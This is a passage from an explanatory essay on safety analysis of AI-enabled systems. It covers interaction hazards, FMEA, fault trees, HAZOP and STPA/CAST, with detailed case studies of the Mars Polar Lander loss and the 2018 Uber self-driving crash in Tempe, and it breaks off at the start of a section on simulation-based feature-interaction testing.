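# Finding Emergent Hazards in AI-Enabled Systems: Safety Analysis of Interactions Between Components and With the Environment

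## How a system can be unsafe when no part has failed

Hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm and the causes behind them. Engineers do this before a system goes into service or while it runs. The practice developed around missiles, aircraft, nuclear plants and chemical works, and for much of its history analysts looked mainly for parts that might break. A system that uses artificial intelligence (AI), such as a driverless car or a hospital's prediction model, can also hurt people when every part meets its specification. The harm then comes from how the parts interact with each other and their surroundings, so inspecting the parts one by one may not reveal the danger.

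Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that comes from interactions among its parts or with its environment, and that nobody could predict by studying any part alone. A traffic jam is an example. A loss is an outcome that the people concerned will not accept, such as a death or a blocked ambulance. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss when conditions around it are unfavourable. For example, train doors that open between stations are a hazard, and they lead to a loss if a passenger is leaning on them.

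This definition of a hazard comes from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) is a central text of the systems view of safety. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) sees a practical advantage in the definition because it directs designers' attention to states that the system should never enter. Designers can control the doors but not where the passenger leans.

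A component failure occurs when a part does not do what its specification says. An interaction hazard is a hazard that can arise even when no component has failed.

Reliability and safety are different properties. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and an engineer can measure it for a valve on a test bench. The valve's safety can't be judged without knowing which plant it is in and what flows through it, which is why Leveson treats safety as an emergent property. A chemical plant can be reliable but unsafe if it makes its product without interruption while leaking poison into the neighbourhood. An old railway signal can have an unreliable cable and still be safe, because its arm drops to "stop" when the cable snaps. The two aims can also conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it may do more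 damage when it bursts because the pressure is higher by then.

### The Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander stopped transmitting, as planned, just before it entered the Martian atmosphere on 3 December 1999, and it never made contact again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a review board to investigate. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concluded that the descent engines had probably shut down too early. The board found the evidence for this compelling, but it could not rule out six other plausible explanations because the lander sent no data during its descent.

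The lander had three legs, which unfolded about 1,500 metres up while the craft still hung from its parachute. A magnetic sensor in each leg signalled when the foot touched the ground. The engines then had to stop within 50 milliseconds, or the lander might tip over. Unfolding the legs also set off the sensors, typically for 5 to 33 milliseconds in ground tests. The flight software sampled each sensor every 10 milliseconds and counted two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. A false signal shorter than 10 milliseconds therefore never registered as a touchdown, one between 10 and 20 milliseconds could register depending on when the samples fell, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always did.

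The software stored the result. About a minute later, when the radar detected an altitude of 40 metres, a second routine checked whether any sensor was stuck in the "on" position, so that the software could ignore it. By then the false signals had stopped and the sensors passed the check, but nothing had erased the stored touchdown. The software was designed to cut the engines if a sensor had passed the check, a touchdown was recorded and the altitude was 40 metres or less. The lander would have dropped from there and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, instead of the planned 2.4.

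Most of these decisions made sense to the people who made them. Sampling started early because sudden jumps in processor load had caused trouble on other missions. The system-level requirements forbade any use of the sensor data until the lander was close to the surface, but engineers did not carry that sentence over into the software specification. JPL also found that a leg test on 16 June 1997 had shown the false signals, and that the programmers reviewed the touchdown code two weeks later without the sensor specialist present. In June 1998 engineers ran a leg deployment with the flight software switched on, but a wiring error hid the sensor response. They corrected the wiring but did not repeat the deployment.

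Whether a part failed here is debatable. Leveson holds that the legs and the software both performed as specified and calls the loss a component interaction accident, while JPL describes a software error. The answer depends on which document counts as the specification. The code met its own specification, which omitted the rule about early data, but violated the requirement one level up. Leveson's reading holds if the component is judged by its own specification. A sceptic could fairly object that almost any software fault becomes an interaction hazard once someone blames the specification instead.

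### Three established methods

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up. Analysts list the components, write down each way they could fail (a valve might stick open, stick shut or leak) and trace the effects of each failure on neighbouring parts and the whole system. They usually score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and deal with the worst first. A variant called FMECA adds a formal ranking by criticality. Analysts normally consider one failure at a time and assume that harm begins with a part that stops doing its job. For a touchdown sensor, the obvious entries are "stuck on" and "stuck off". The lander's engineers tested the software with a sensor stuck on, and it correctly ignored that sensor. JPL thought this result had given the team some confidence, but the engineers never tested a brief false signal from a healthy sensor.

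Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, starting with an unwanted event at the top and tracing its causes down to basic events such as a pump breaking down. An AND gate joins causes that must occur together, and an OR gate joins causes any one of which is enough. Suppose that a plant loses cooling if both of its pumps fail or if their shared power supply fails, and that each pump fails on one demand in 100 and the supply on one in 1,000. The pumps fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The top event then has probability 1 − (1 − 0.0001)(1 − 0.001), or about 0.0011. Nearly all of this comes from the power supply, so a third pump would reduce it only slightly. This calculation is valid only if the basic events are independent and their failure rates are known. An analyst who thinks of an unsafe interaction can add it to the tree as an event, but will seldom have a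 credible probability for it.

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry. People who know the plant go through its drawings section by section and state what each section should do, for example carry coolant from a tank to a reactor at a certain rate. They then combine that intention with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than". For "reverse flow", they ask what could push coolant backwards, what would happen as a result and what would stop it. HAZOP assumes that danger appears as a departure from the design intention, which an operator or an upstream process can cause as well as a broken part. But if the intention itself is wrong, the plant can operate exactly as intended and still do harm.

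### Why interactions outgrow inspection

A team that tried to check every group of interacting components directly would soon run out of time. Ten components form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, 10 × 9 × 8 / 6 = 120 triples, and 2¹⁰ − 10 − 1 = 1,013 groups of two or more. Twenty components form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples, and more than one million groups of two or more.

Conditions in the environment multiply the number of cases. Five conditions that are either present or absent, such as rain, darkness or a closed road, combine in 32 ways, so the 45 pairs become 1,440 cases to consider. Differences in order and timing add more. The lander's fault involved few parts, but it required a false signal that lasted long enough, followed by a check after the signal had faded.

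Raw counts of combinations overstate the work of analysis, because many pairs of parts in a sensibly built system never exchange anything. The number of combinations that matter depends on how closely the designers have coupled the parts.

### The systems position

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory of accidents around that closeness, which he published in 1984 as *Normal Accidents*. Two properties put a system at risk. Interactive complexity is the potential for unplanned interactions that operators cannot see or cannot grasp in time. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly changes the state of others, leaving little slack for recovery. Perrow argued that systems with both properties will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent, and that society should not build them where the consequences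 would be extreme.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, agree with Perrow that complexity and tight coupling cause accidents, but not that these accidents are inevitable. They argue that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, and was right that spare parts and extra safety devices add complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt. But designers can also simplify a system or loosen its couplings. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors with limited handovers between them and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. Dulac and colleagues also note that Perrow wrote about combinations of failures, but parts that have not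 failed can interact unsafely too.

Leveson's theory, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. Its basic unit is the safety constraint, a rule about what the system must never do. For the lander, one constraint is that the engines must not stop before the craft reaches the surface. An accident happens when nothing adequately enforces a constraint, whether the immediate trigger is a broken part, an outside disturbance or an interaction between sound parts. Enforcement can be as simple as a cabinet door that breaks the electrical circuit when someone opens it. Replacing the door switch with a sensor, a computer and a command to cut the power adds several ways for the protection to go wrong.

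Leveson lists four things that any controller, human or software, needs: a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of the process's state. Many accidents start with a wrong model. The lander's software, for example, had recorded that the craft was on the ground when it was 40 metres above it.

STAMP applies the same reasoning to people and organisations. A control structure is a diagram of who or what commands what, and what feedback returns. It can extend from an actuator up through engineers and managers to a regulator. On the Mars project, the missing feedback included test results from the mechanical engineers that, as far as JPL could tell, did not reach the people writing the software in time. Analysts use STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis, to search such a diagram in advance for commands that would be hazardous in their context. Because STAMP is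 so broad, almost any accident looks like inadequate control in hindsight. A STAMP account of the lander therefore doesn't prove that an analyst using the theory in 1998 would have found the fault.

DNV's *Reductionism vs Systems approach*, an essay from the Norwegian ship-classification and certification company, offers a scheme for checking that an analyst's model of a system leaves nothing out. It has four headings:

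- Composition: the parts. For the lander these include the legs, sensors, software and engines.
- Environment: the outside things and conditions that act on the system, such as Martian gravity and the ground.
- Structure: the relations among the parts and with the environment, such as the path from sensor to software to engine.
- Mechanisms: the processes that drive the behaviour, here the routine that sampled, stored and checked the signals.

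A parts list covers only a system's composition, and the lander's fault lay mostly in the mechanisms. DNV recommends using several models at different levels of abstraction, because no single model reveals every kind of cause. It lists missing or wrong requirements among the most common sources of unsafe behaviour. DNV goes too far in claiming that the older methods use no model of the system, since a fault tree is a model of how causes combine. It argues for its scheme through an extended comparison with needles in a haystack and reports no trial of it. DNV concedes that the scheme cannot guarantee that analysts will find every hazard.

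### What taking a system apart does well

Advocates of a systems approach accept that traditional methods work in some cases. Leveson (2004) says that models based on chains of events work well for losses caused by physical component failure and for relatively simple systems, and DNV calls the traditional strategy adequate for simple systems. Decomposition is sound when parts behave the same alone as they do together, no feedback loops connect them, and their interactions are simple enough to examine in pairs. Much structural engineering meets these conditions.

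Parts do break, and failure rates from years of service let engineers compare two designs or decide whether a second pump is worth its cost. STAMP does not provide such numbers. Leveson replies that attempts to extend probabilistic risk assessment to software and management have been disappointing. That is a good reason to distrust such figures for software, but it does not justify giving them up for pumps. Established practice also has institutional support. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) counts FMEA among the basic tools of the field, alongside standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electrical and electronic systems. Manufacturers that follow these practices produce records that assessors know how to read.

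The Mars lander, which Leveson cites against the older methods, is also evidence for them. After a sister spacecraft was lost in September 1999, JPL assembled more than 50 senior specialists, who drew up a fault tree for the landing. According to JPL, the tree included a premature trigger of the touchdown sensor, but the specialists raised no concern because the contractor's description of the software design and testing satisfied them. After the lander was lost, work on another fault tree led engineers to a separate error in the software that should have switched the lander to its backup receiver. The board advised using fault trees or something similar earlier and across the whole system. A traditional method could therefore find the touchdown hazard, even though it arose from an interaction. The specialists then erred by relying on an account of how the code was supposed to behave.

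### What AI adds

That step becomes harder when a component has learned its behaviour. Engineers give a conventional component a written specification. The National Academies committee explains that a machine-learning component's specification is its training examples, which are always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every possible input. If a vision model misjudges a type of vehicle that was absent from its training data, it has not violated any written requirement. This makes the boundary between a component failure and an interaction hazard, already debatable for the Mars lander, much less clear.

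Learned components also react to their inputs in ways that their developers did not choose. One image classifier built to tell bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as a sign of a bear. Training tends to favor accuracy on common cases over accuracy on rare ones, so errors become more frequent when a rare case becomes common. This can happen when a medical imaging system moves from a university hospital to one with different patients. Developers try to contain the problem by defining an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions (roads, weather, speeds, users) in which a system is meant to work. But a car that uses a learned detector to watch for fog will sometimes be wrong about whether it has left its ODD.

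Updates can also make a system unsafe without any part failing. A system in the open world keeps encountering things its developers did not foresee, and the National Academies committee concludes that developers must keep collecting data and retraining after release. Each retraining can change a component that other components depend on. Suppose a car's planning software brakes only for objects that the vision model reports with high confidence, and engineers retrain the vision model in a way that slightly lowers its confidence scores. The car now brakes late, even though the new model may recognise more objects than the old one and the planner is unchanged, with its old test results still on file.

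### Where interaction hazards arise

The vision model and the planner are examples of interacting components, as are the lander's legs and flight software. People can be components too. When a driver watches the road less because the automation usually works, that reduced attention affects how the car behaves.

A system and its environment can affect each other. Fog degrades a camera image whatever the car does, but some systems change the surroundings they later measure. Dobbe describes software that predicts where crime will occur. Police who already over-patrol certain neighbourhoods make more arrests there, and those arrests become data for retraining the model. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes its own later input. Correcting the model's mathematics alone would not break the loop, because part of it depends on how the police act.

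Hazards can also arise from interactions between many systems that are each acceptable alone. Leveson gives the example of aircraft that each take the best route to a popular airport and all arrive at once. For DNV, an autonomous ship's environment includes other ships, which are themselves complex systems, and predicting what they will do requires a model of how they make decisions. Testing one ship or car, however thoroughly, does not show what a hundred of them will do together. Whether such a hazard counts as an interaction between components or with the environment depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. For a company that dispatches driverless cars, the fleet is one system with many components, but for someone studying a single car, the other cars are separate systems in its environment.

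## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: tracing unsafe control

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. The software was in control, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel as the "vehicle operator", whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

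The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning blame, spent 20 months on the case. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), draws on the car's logs and cameras, which recorded events to a fraction of a second. Investigators found no mechanical defect in the car, and the driving software logged no sensor or system fault during the trip.

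### The last six seconds

By 9:58 p.m. the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. It was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) in the right-hand lane, just under the limit, on a dry road with street lighting. Herzberg was crossing the road from the left, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk.

The car carried radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The software used their data to classify each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its previously recorded positions and a goal assigned to its class. For example, the software assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object and treated it as stationary.

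Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the positions it had recorded under the old class. It then treated someone who had been walking across the road for several seconds as a new object with no recorded positions. The NTSB compiled the following sequence from the logs.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
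| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around the object |
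| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Software registers an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm sounds; software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | No change | No change | Operator turns the wheel |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Doing so would have helped only in part, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It could still predict that they would cross, but only from their speed and only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

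Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or a deceleration that changed faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency the software held back its braking for one second, a feature that Uber called action suppression. During that second the software checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber added the pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software played no sound when the pause began. When the pause ended, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

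The braking limits mattered as much as the pause. If deceleration can grow by only 5 metres per second squared each second, the car needs 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum of 7, and only 1.2 seconds remained. By a rough estimate from the logged speeds, immediate braking within those limits would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35. But Tempe police calculated that the car itself could brake at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop from 43 mph in about 21 metres, which was roughly the distance left.

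The operator was looking down for most of this time. Video from a camera facing her shows her eyes dropping towards the bottom of the centre console six seconds before the impact and coming back up about one second before it. She had put her phone there at the start of the trip, and records from the streaming service show a television programme playing throughout. She braked 0.7 seconds after the car hit Herzberg. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators logged unusual events, but the tablet recorded no input from her.

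### The emergency braking that Uber switched off

The XC90 left the factory with City Safety, which warns the driver of a collision ahead and brakes if the driver does not react. It can recognise pedestrians and cyclists. On Uber's test cars, it worked while a person was driving and turned off whenever Uber's software took over. Volvo and Uber both considered City Safety incompatible with Uber's system. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each might misread the other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands that arrived together.

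After the crash, Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done. Its engineers made 20 versions of Herzberg's walk, with different speeds and angles based on the video. City Safety warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before the impact. When the driver did not react, the car missed her in 17 of the 20 versions, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

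Volvo had an interest in that result, and in its model it assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a steady pace. City Safety's pedestrian function also worked only up to 43 mph, almost exactly the car's speed when the brakes would have come on. A physical test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, supports the simulation. Thatcham drove a standard XC90 at the speed of the crash towards a motorised dummy with a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably. This evidence supports little more than the NTSB's conclusion that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

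Within nine months of the crash, Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking command would take priority. The conflict between the two companies' systems had been real, but the engineers were able to resolve it once the crash gave them a reason to.

### Losses and hazards

Analysts can use STPA, a hazard analysis method that Leveson built on the STAMP theory of safety as control, to search for such problems before anyone is hurt. Leveson and Thomas's (2018) handbook for practitioners divides the method into four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, list the unsafe control actions, and work out the scenarios that could lead to those actions.

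Stakeholders first agree on which losses they will not accept. For a car, *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) lists death or serious injury, damage to the vehicle or to things outside it, an incomplete journey, and dissatisfied customers. The analysts then identify the hazards that could lead to these losses. One of Thomas's hazards, labeled H-1 here, directly fits the Tempe crash because the vehicle does not maintain a safe distance from nearby objects.

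Leveson and Thomas require a hazard to describe a state of the whole system that designers or operators can influence. The description may not include the word "unsafe", since that would make the definition circular. "Brake failure" and "the operator is distracted" are possible causes of hazards, and an analyst who starts with them has already decided where to look. At Tempe, an analyst who started with brake failure would have found that the brakes worked.

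The analyst inverts each hazard to get a safety constraint, such as "The car must keep a safe distance from nearby objects." The handbook also describes a second form of constraint, which states what must happen to limit the loss if the hazard occurs anyway. For a test car, this might be "If the car comes too close to a person, it must lose as much speed as possible before any impact." Uber's software violated that constraint by design, because it did not brake hard for a collision it could not prevent. An analyst who wrote down the constraint and compared it with the design would have found a serious conflict in the first step.

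### The control structure

In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. Thomas's diagram of a self-driving test programme puts the safety driver directly above the car, and the trainers, test planners, engineers, reviewers and managers further up. The control structure of Uber's programme in March 2018, drawn from the NTSB findings, has five levels.

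| Level | Commands it gives | Feedback it receives | Weakness in March 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Safety standards, conditions for testing | Developers' safety reports | Arizona asked for no application if an operator was in the car; federal safety reports were voluntary |
| Uber | Routes, rules, training, staffing | In-car video, event logs | Managers seldom watched the video |
| Operator | Steering, braking, switching the software off | View of the road, tablet, alarms | No signal when the software held back braking |
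| Driving software | Steering, throttle, braking | Radar, lidar, cameras | Position history lost when an object's class changed |
| Vehicle | None; it carries out commands | None | Volvo's emergency braking off |

An arrow in such a diagram means that someone can send a command, and Leveson and Thomas warn against assuming that anyone will obey it. Uber's ban on phones is an example. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, posters next to the drivers' lounge in Tempe read "It can wait", and operators could be fired for using a phone at the wheel. But managers checked the video infrequently, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed the video of the operator in the crash.

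Uber had also reduced the crew in each car from two people to one. Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and logged events on a laptop. Uber then installed the tablet, decided that one person could do both jobs, and used the staff it saved to put more cars on the road. Although the second employee's official task was to take notes, a colleague in the next seat can also notice a hazard or see that the driver is watching television on a phone. Control structures drawn before and after the change would have shown the loss of this feedback channel.

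### Four ways for a command to be unsafe

In the third step, analysts take each command in the diagram and ask how it could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas give four possibilities, which look like this for the software's braking command:

- Not given: the software does not brake while a pedestrian is in the car's path.
- Given: the software brakes hard on a clear road while another car is close behind.
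- Mistimed or out of order: the software brakes too late while a pedestrian is in the car's path.
- Wrong duration: the software releases the brakes before the pedestrian has left the car's path.

A complete entry includes the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the resulting hazard, which is H-1 in all four cases. The context is essential because it determines whether braking is safe.

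Braking on a clear road was a practical concern for Uber. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, its test cars were in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed a sudden stop. Still, the one-second pause protected against unnecessary braking commands but risked making necessary ones late, and a table that lists both hazards shows this tradeoff.

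The four categories, which Leveson and Thomas call provably complete, may cover every way a command can go wrong, but they do not cover every context in which it would be dangerous. An analyst using the method will ask when late braking would be dangerous, but must still think of the case where somebody crosses at night, away from a crosswalk, with a bicycle.

The handbook also treats STPA as a worst-case analysis, so an unsafe control action stays on the list even if something else is supposed to catch it. Under this rule, an engineer at Uber could not have removed "the software brakes too late" on the grounds that the operator would step in.

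### One late command, traced to its causes

The fourth step explains how an unsafe control action could happen. One example is the entry "The driving software gives the braking command too late while a pedestrian is in the car's path". At Tempe the software never ordered emergency braking and only planned a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact, so the crash also fits the entry "not given", which has the same causes.

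Thomas uses a very similar example, in which the controller gives no braking command although there is an obstacle ahead. One diagram shows possible causes, including missing or delayed feedback, a wrong model of the situation, a flawed decision rule and conflicting commands from another controller. A separate diagram covers the case where the controller commands braking but the car does not stop, perhaps because a part has broken. The Tempe evidence concerns a late braking command, and the causes of that delay lie in classification, prediction, the braking delay and supervision.

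The software kept changing its label for the person pushing a bicycle and discarded the position history each time, so its model of the road was wrong. Some label changes were to be expected, because a person pushing a bicycle does not fit neatly into any of the classes. The resulting constraint is that the software must keep an object's recorded positions when its class changes.

*Prediction.* The software predicted an object's path from goals assigned to its class, and no class had the goal of crossing the road at that location. A rule that cyclists follow their lane is usually right, as is a classifier that corrects itself as better data arrives. Combined with the loss of tracking history, however, they led the software to treat one woman crossing the road as a series of new objects, each either stationary or travelling alongside the car. The resulting constraints are that the software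 must allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere and must not assume that an object is stationary just because it cannot identify it.

After the software had correctly placed Herzberg in the car's path, a bad decision rule delayed braking. The constraint is that the software must brake immediately when a collision is imminent, as hard as the road allows, even if braking can only reduce the impact. Uber adopted most of this after the crash. It phased out the delay, allowed braking to build up four times as fast, and let the software brake to soften a collision. The company reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms. But it was now testing at up to 25 mph instead of 45, so this does not prove that the original worry about false alarms was baseless at the higher speed.

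*Supervision.* The pause made sense only if the operator was ready to act, but the car did not alert her when it began. Even an operator watching the road could not have known whether the software was about to brake. She had completed this route 73 times with the software in control, so she had some reason to expect it to cope. One safety constraint is that the car must alert the operator as soon as the software holds back a response. Another, at the company level, is that Uber must find out within seconds when an operator stops watching the road. Uber later put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that chimes and sends a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

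The same reasoning applies to the regulator, at the top of the control structure. If safety depends on the operator's attention, the regulator needs to know how the company keeps the operator attentive. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require developers to submit a plan for managing inattentive operators, and that a group of experts evaluate the plan before the state grants a permit.

Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software. The new version identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, started braking more than 4 seconds before that impact and avoided the collision. This was an easy test because Uber had repaired the software after the accident, so the result is only weak evidence that the software would handle other unusual pedestrians safely.

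### CAST and the organisation behind the car

Analysts who start from an accident use a related method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory). According to Thomas, analysts use CAST to find the inadequate control that caused a past accident, and STPA to find inadequate control in a system whether or not it has had one. Both methods use a control structure, but in CAST the analyst asks what each controller should have prevented, what it did instead, and why that seemed reasonable at the time.

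The reasons behind these decisions matter because they determine the remedy. The engineers who wrote the one-second pause wanted to stop the car from braking for hazards that weren't there, and the managers who removed the second employee thought the tablet had made the job easier. If an investigation concludes only that the operator was watching television, the company dismisses her and replaces her with another lone operator, who has the same alarm that sounds 0.2 seconds before impact. Other researchers have since analyzed this crash with several methods, including CAST.

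*Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) examines Uber more closely than the accident report did. Macrae collected 48 public documents on the crash: investigation files, Uber's own safety reviews, and press reports based on interviews and leaked material. Macrae coded each passage, grouped the codes into recurring patterns, and sorted the patterns into five sources of risk: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (what people in the company knew and did not know), and cultural.

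The organisational patterns include the missing alert to the operator, the reduced supervision after the second employee left, and the near absence of outside regulation. Uber also had no safety management system for its road tests and nobody whose main job was operational safety. The company did have a technical system safety team, as the NTSB records, but the head of operations also served as safety manager and had no experience in safety management.

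Macrae's study is most useful for its account of how these patterns contributed to one another. Press reports linked the switch to a single operator with pressure to accumulate self-driving miles, a figure the industry liked to publicise. They also described a target, set in November 2017, of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and said that Uber removed emergency braking a few days later. Uber told the NTSB that it did so to avoid dangerous manoeuvres after false alarms. Both explanations can be true, because braking for a false alarm also jolts passengers. But accepting later braking for a smoother ride is a different problem from trading one safety risk against another, and the public evidence doesn't settle which Uber was doing.

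According to other reports, serious near misses at Uber, including one in which a test car drove on the pavement, went unreviewed for days because the fleet had grown too large for the staff who analysed its data. Employees who thought the cars were unsafe reportedly had no authority to halt testing.

Macrae calls the framework provisional because it rests on one case and partly on contested reporting. Nearly all the reporting on the causes also dates from after Herzberg's death, when people were looking for faults. Some of the same patterns may have existed at competitors whose cars had killed nobody, and a single case cannot show how much each pattern contributed to the crash.

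### Did nothing fail?

Some parts of the system did not do their jobs in the Tempe crash, so it was not purely an interaction accident. This is true even though the car had no defect, the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software followed its rules to the end.

Some of the components were plainly poor designs. A prediction program that discards an object's recent positions is hard to defend, even if it meets its specification. The NTSB found that Uber's collision avoidance was in some respects weaker than the Volvo system it replaced. The classifier is also a doubtful case, because its job included recognising pedestrians and it failed to recognise one in more than five seconds. Someone could reply that no specification required it to succeed every time, and the same argument about specifications arose over the Mars lander.

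The operator is the clearest exception. If a component fails when it does not meet its specification, she failed, because Uber's rules required her to watch the road and not use her phone. The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. This operator had looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, including 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road one lap earlier.

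Defenders of the systems view can accept all of this and still ask why one person's attention was the last protection left. Decades of research show that people are bad at monitoring automation when they seldom have to intervene, and the NTSB called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of the resulting complacency. Uber allowed operators to drive for up to four and a half hours before a compulsory break. Its written rule described what the company needed from operators, but designers cannot rely on people to follow such a rule. The official finding also lists Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. The other factors it lists are Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's own decision, while impaired by drugs, to cross where she did.

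This reply is convincing as a guide to prevention but less convincing as a full explanation of what the operator did. Streaming a programme for the whole trip goes beyond a lapse of attention, and the NTSB described her longest downward look as deliberate. It also may not have been a dependable car that made her complacent. According to press reports that Macrae cites, operators across the fleet intervened once every one to three miles in the weeks before the crash, although on this trip she had taken over only once, 19 minutes before the crash.

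The Tempe crash is a mixed case. The operator failed to do her job and some of the software was badly designed, but interactions made those weaknesses fatal. The pause in braking relied on an alert operator, and she worked alone because Uber thought a tablet could replace her colleague. Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which relied on neither person, was switched off. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death, and a second operator or Volvo's system might have too.

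### What an analysis beforehand could have found

People at Uber already knew about much of the danger. Trainers used motorised dummies to teach operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators said they routinely met such people. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Yet the software had no provision for this hazard, and anyone who compared the training material with the software's list of goals could have noticed the gap.

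The one-second pause, the braking limits and the disabling of Volvo's system were all deliberate. An analyst who reached the entry "too late" in the third step would have had to ask how long the software was allowed to wait, and an engineer could have answered. The 18 operators caught with phones were evidence that the last safeguard was unreliable. In a separate statement, Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and wrote that only its exact time and place could not have been foreseen.

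Landsberg wrote after the crash, with access to the logs. Before the crash, Uber could not have used STPA to decide how to balance late braking against unnecessary braking, because STPA produces no probabilities. Uber would have needed data on how often the false alarms occurred and what they led to. It is also unclear who would have done the analysis. Uber's technical safety team might well have analyzed only the car, leaving out staffing and phone use, and Uber had no operational safety department to act on the findings.

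The loss of position history would have been the hardest part to find on paper. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to begin with an abstract control structure and add detail later, and at the abstract level the prediction software is a single box. An analyst would have had to look inside it, read the rule about changed classes and ask how often a class changes in traffic. The answer is not in any diagram, but Uber could have found it by running the software against many simulated people, with and without bicycles, crossing at different places and speeds. According to the reports Macrae collected, simulation was not a central part of Uber's programme, and incompatibilities between the simulator and the driving software made such tests difficult to run.

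## Driving features that compete for the same brakes: searching in simulation

Engineers can simulate thousands of drives, but the car handles most randomly chosen scenarios safely, and engineers who choose scenarios by hand are likely to pick dangers they already know. In search-based testing, a program chooses the scenarios. It simulates one, measures how close the car came to violating a safety requirement, then changes the scenario slightly and tries again, keeping the changes that bring the car closer to a violation.

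The method works well for finding feature interactions, in which one feature affects the behaviour of another. These are common in cars because engineers usually develop functions such as cruise control and emergency braking separately. Uber avoided one such interaction by turning off Volvo's emergency braking. A car that keeps all its features on needs rules for choosing between their commands, and those rules can be wrong.

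Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, searched for wrong rules in two versions of a partly self-driving system from the Luxembourg company IEE. The system had four features:

- Cruise control adjusts speed and steering to keep a safe distance from the car ahead.
- Traffic sign recognition brakes, accelerates or steers to obey signs.
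- Pedestrian protection brakes for people in the car's path.
- Emergency braking does the same for other objects.

All four features can operate the brakes and the throttle. At every time step, an integration component collects their commands and decides which ones the car carries out.

### Following a faster car past a speed limit

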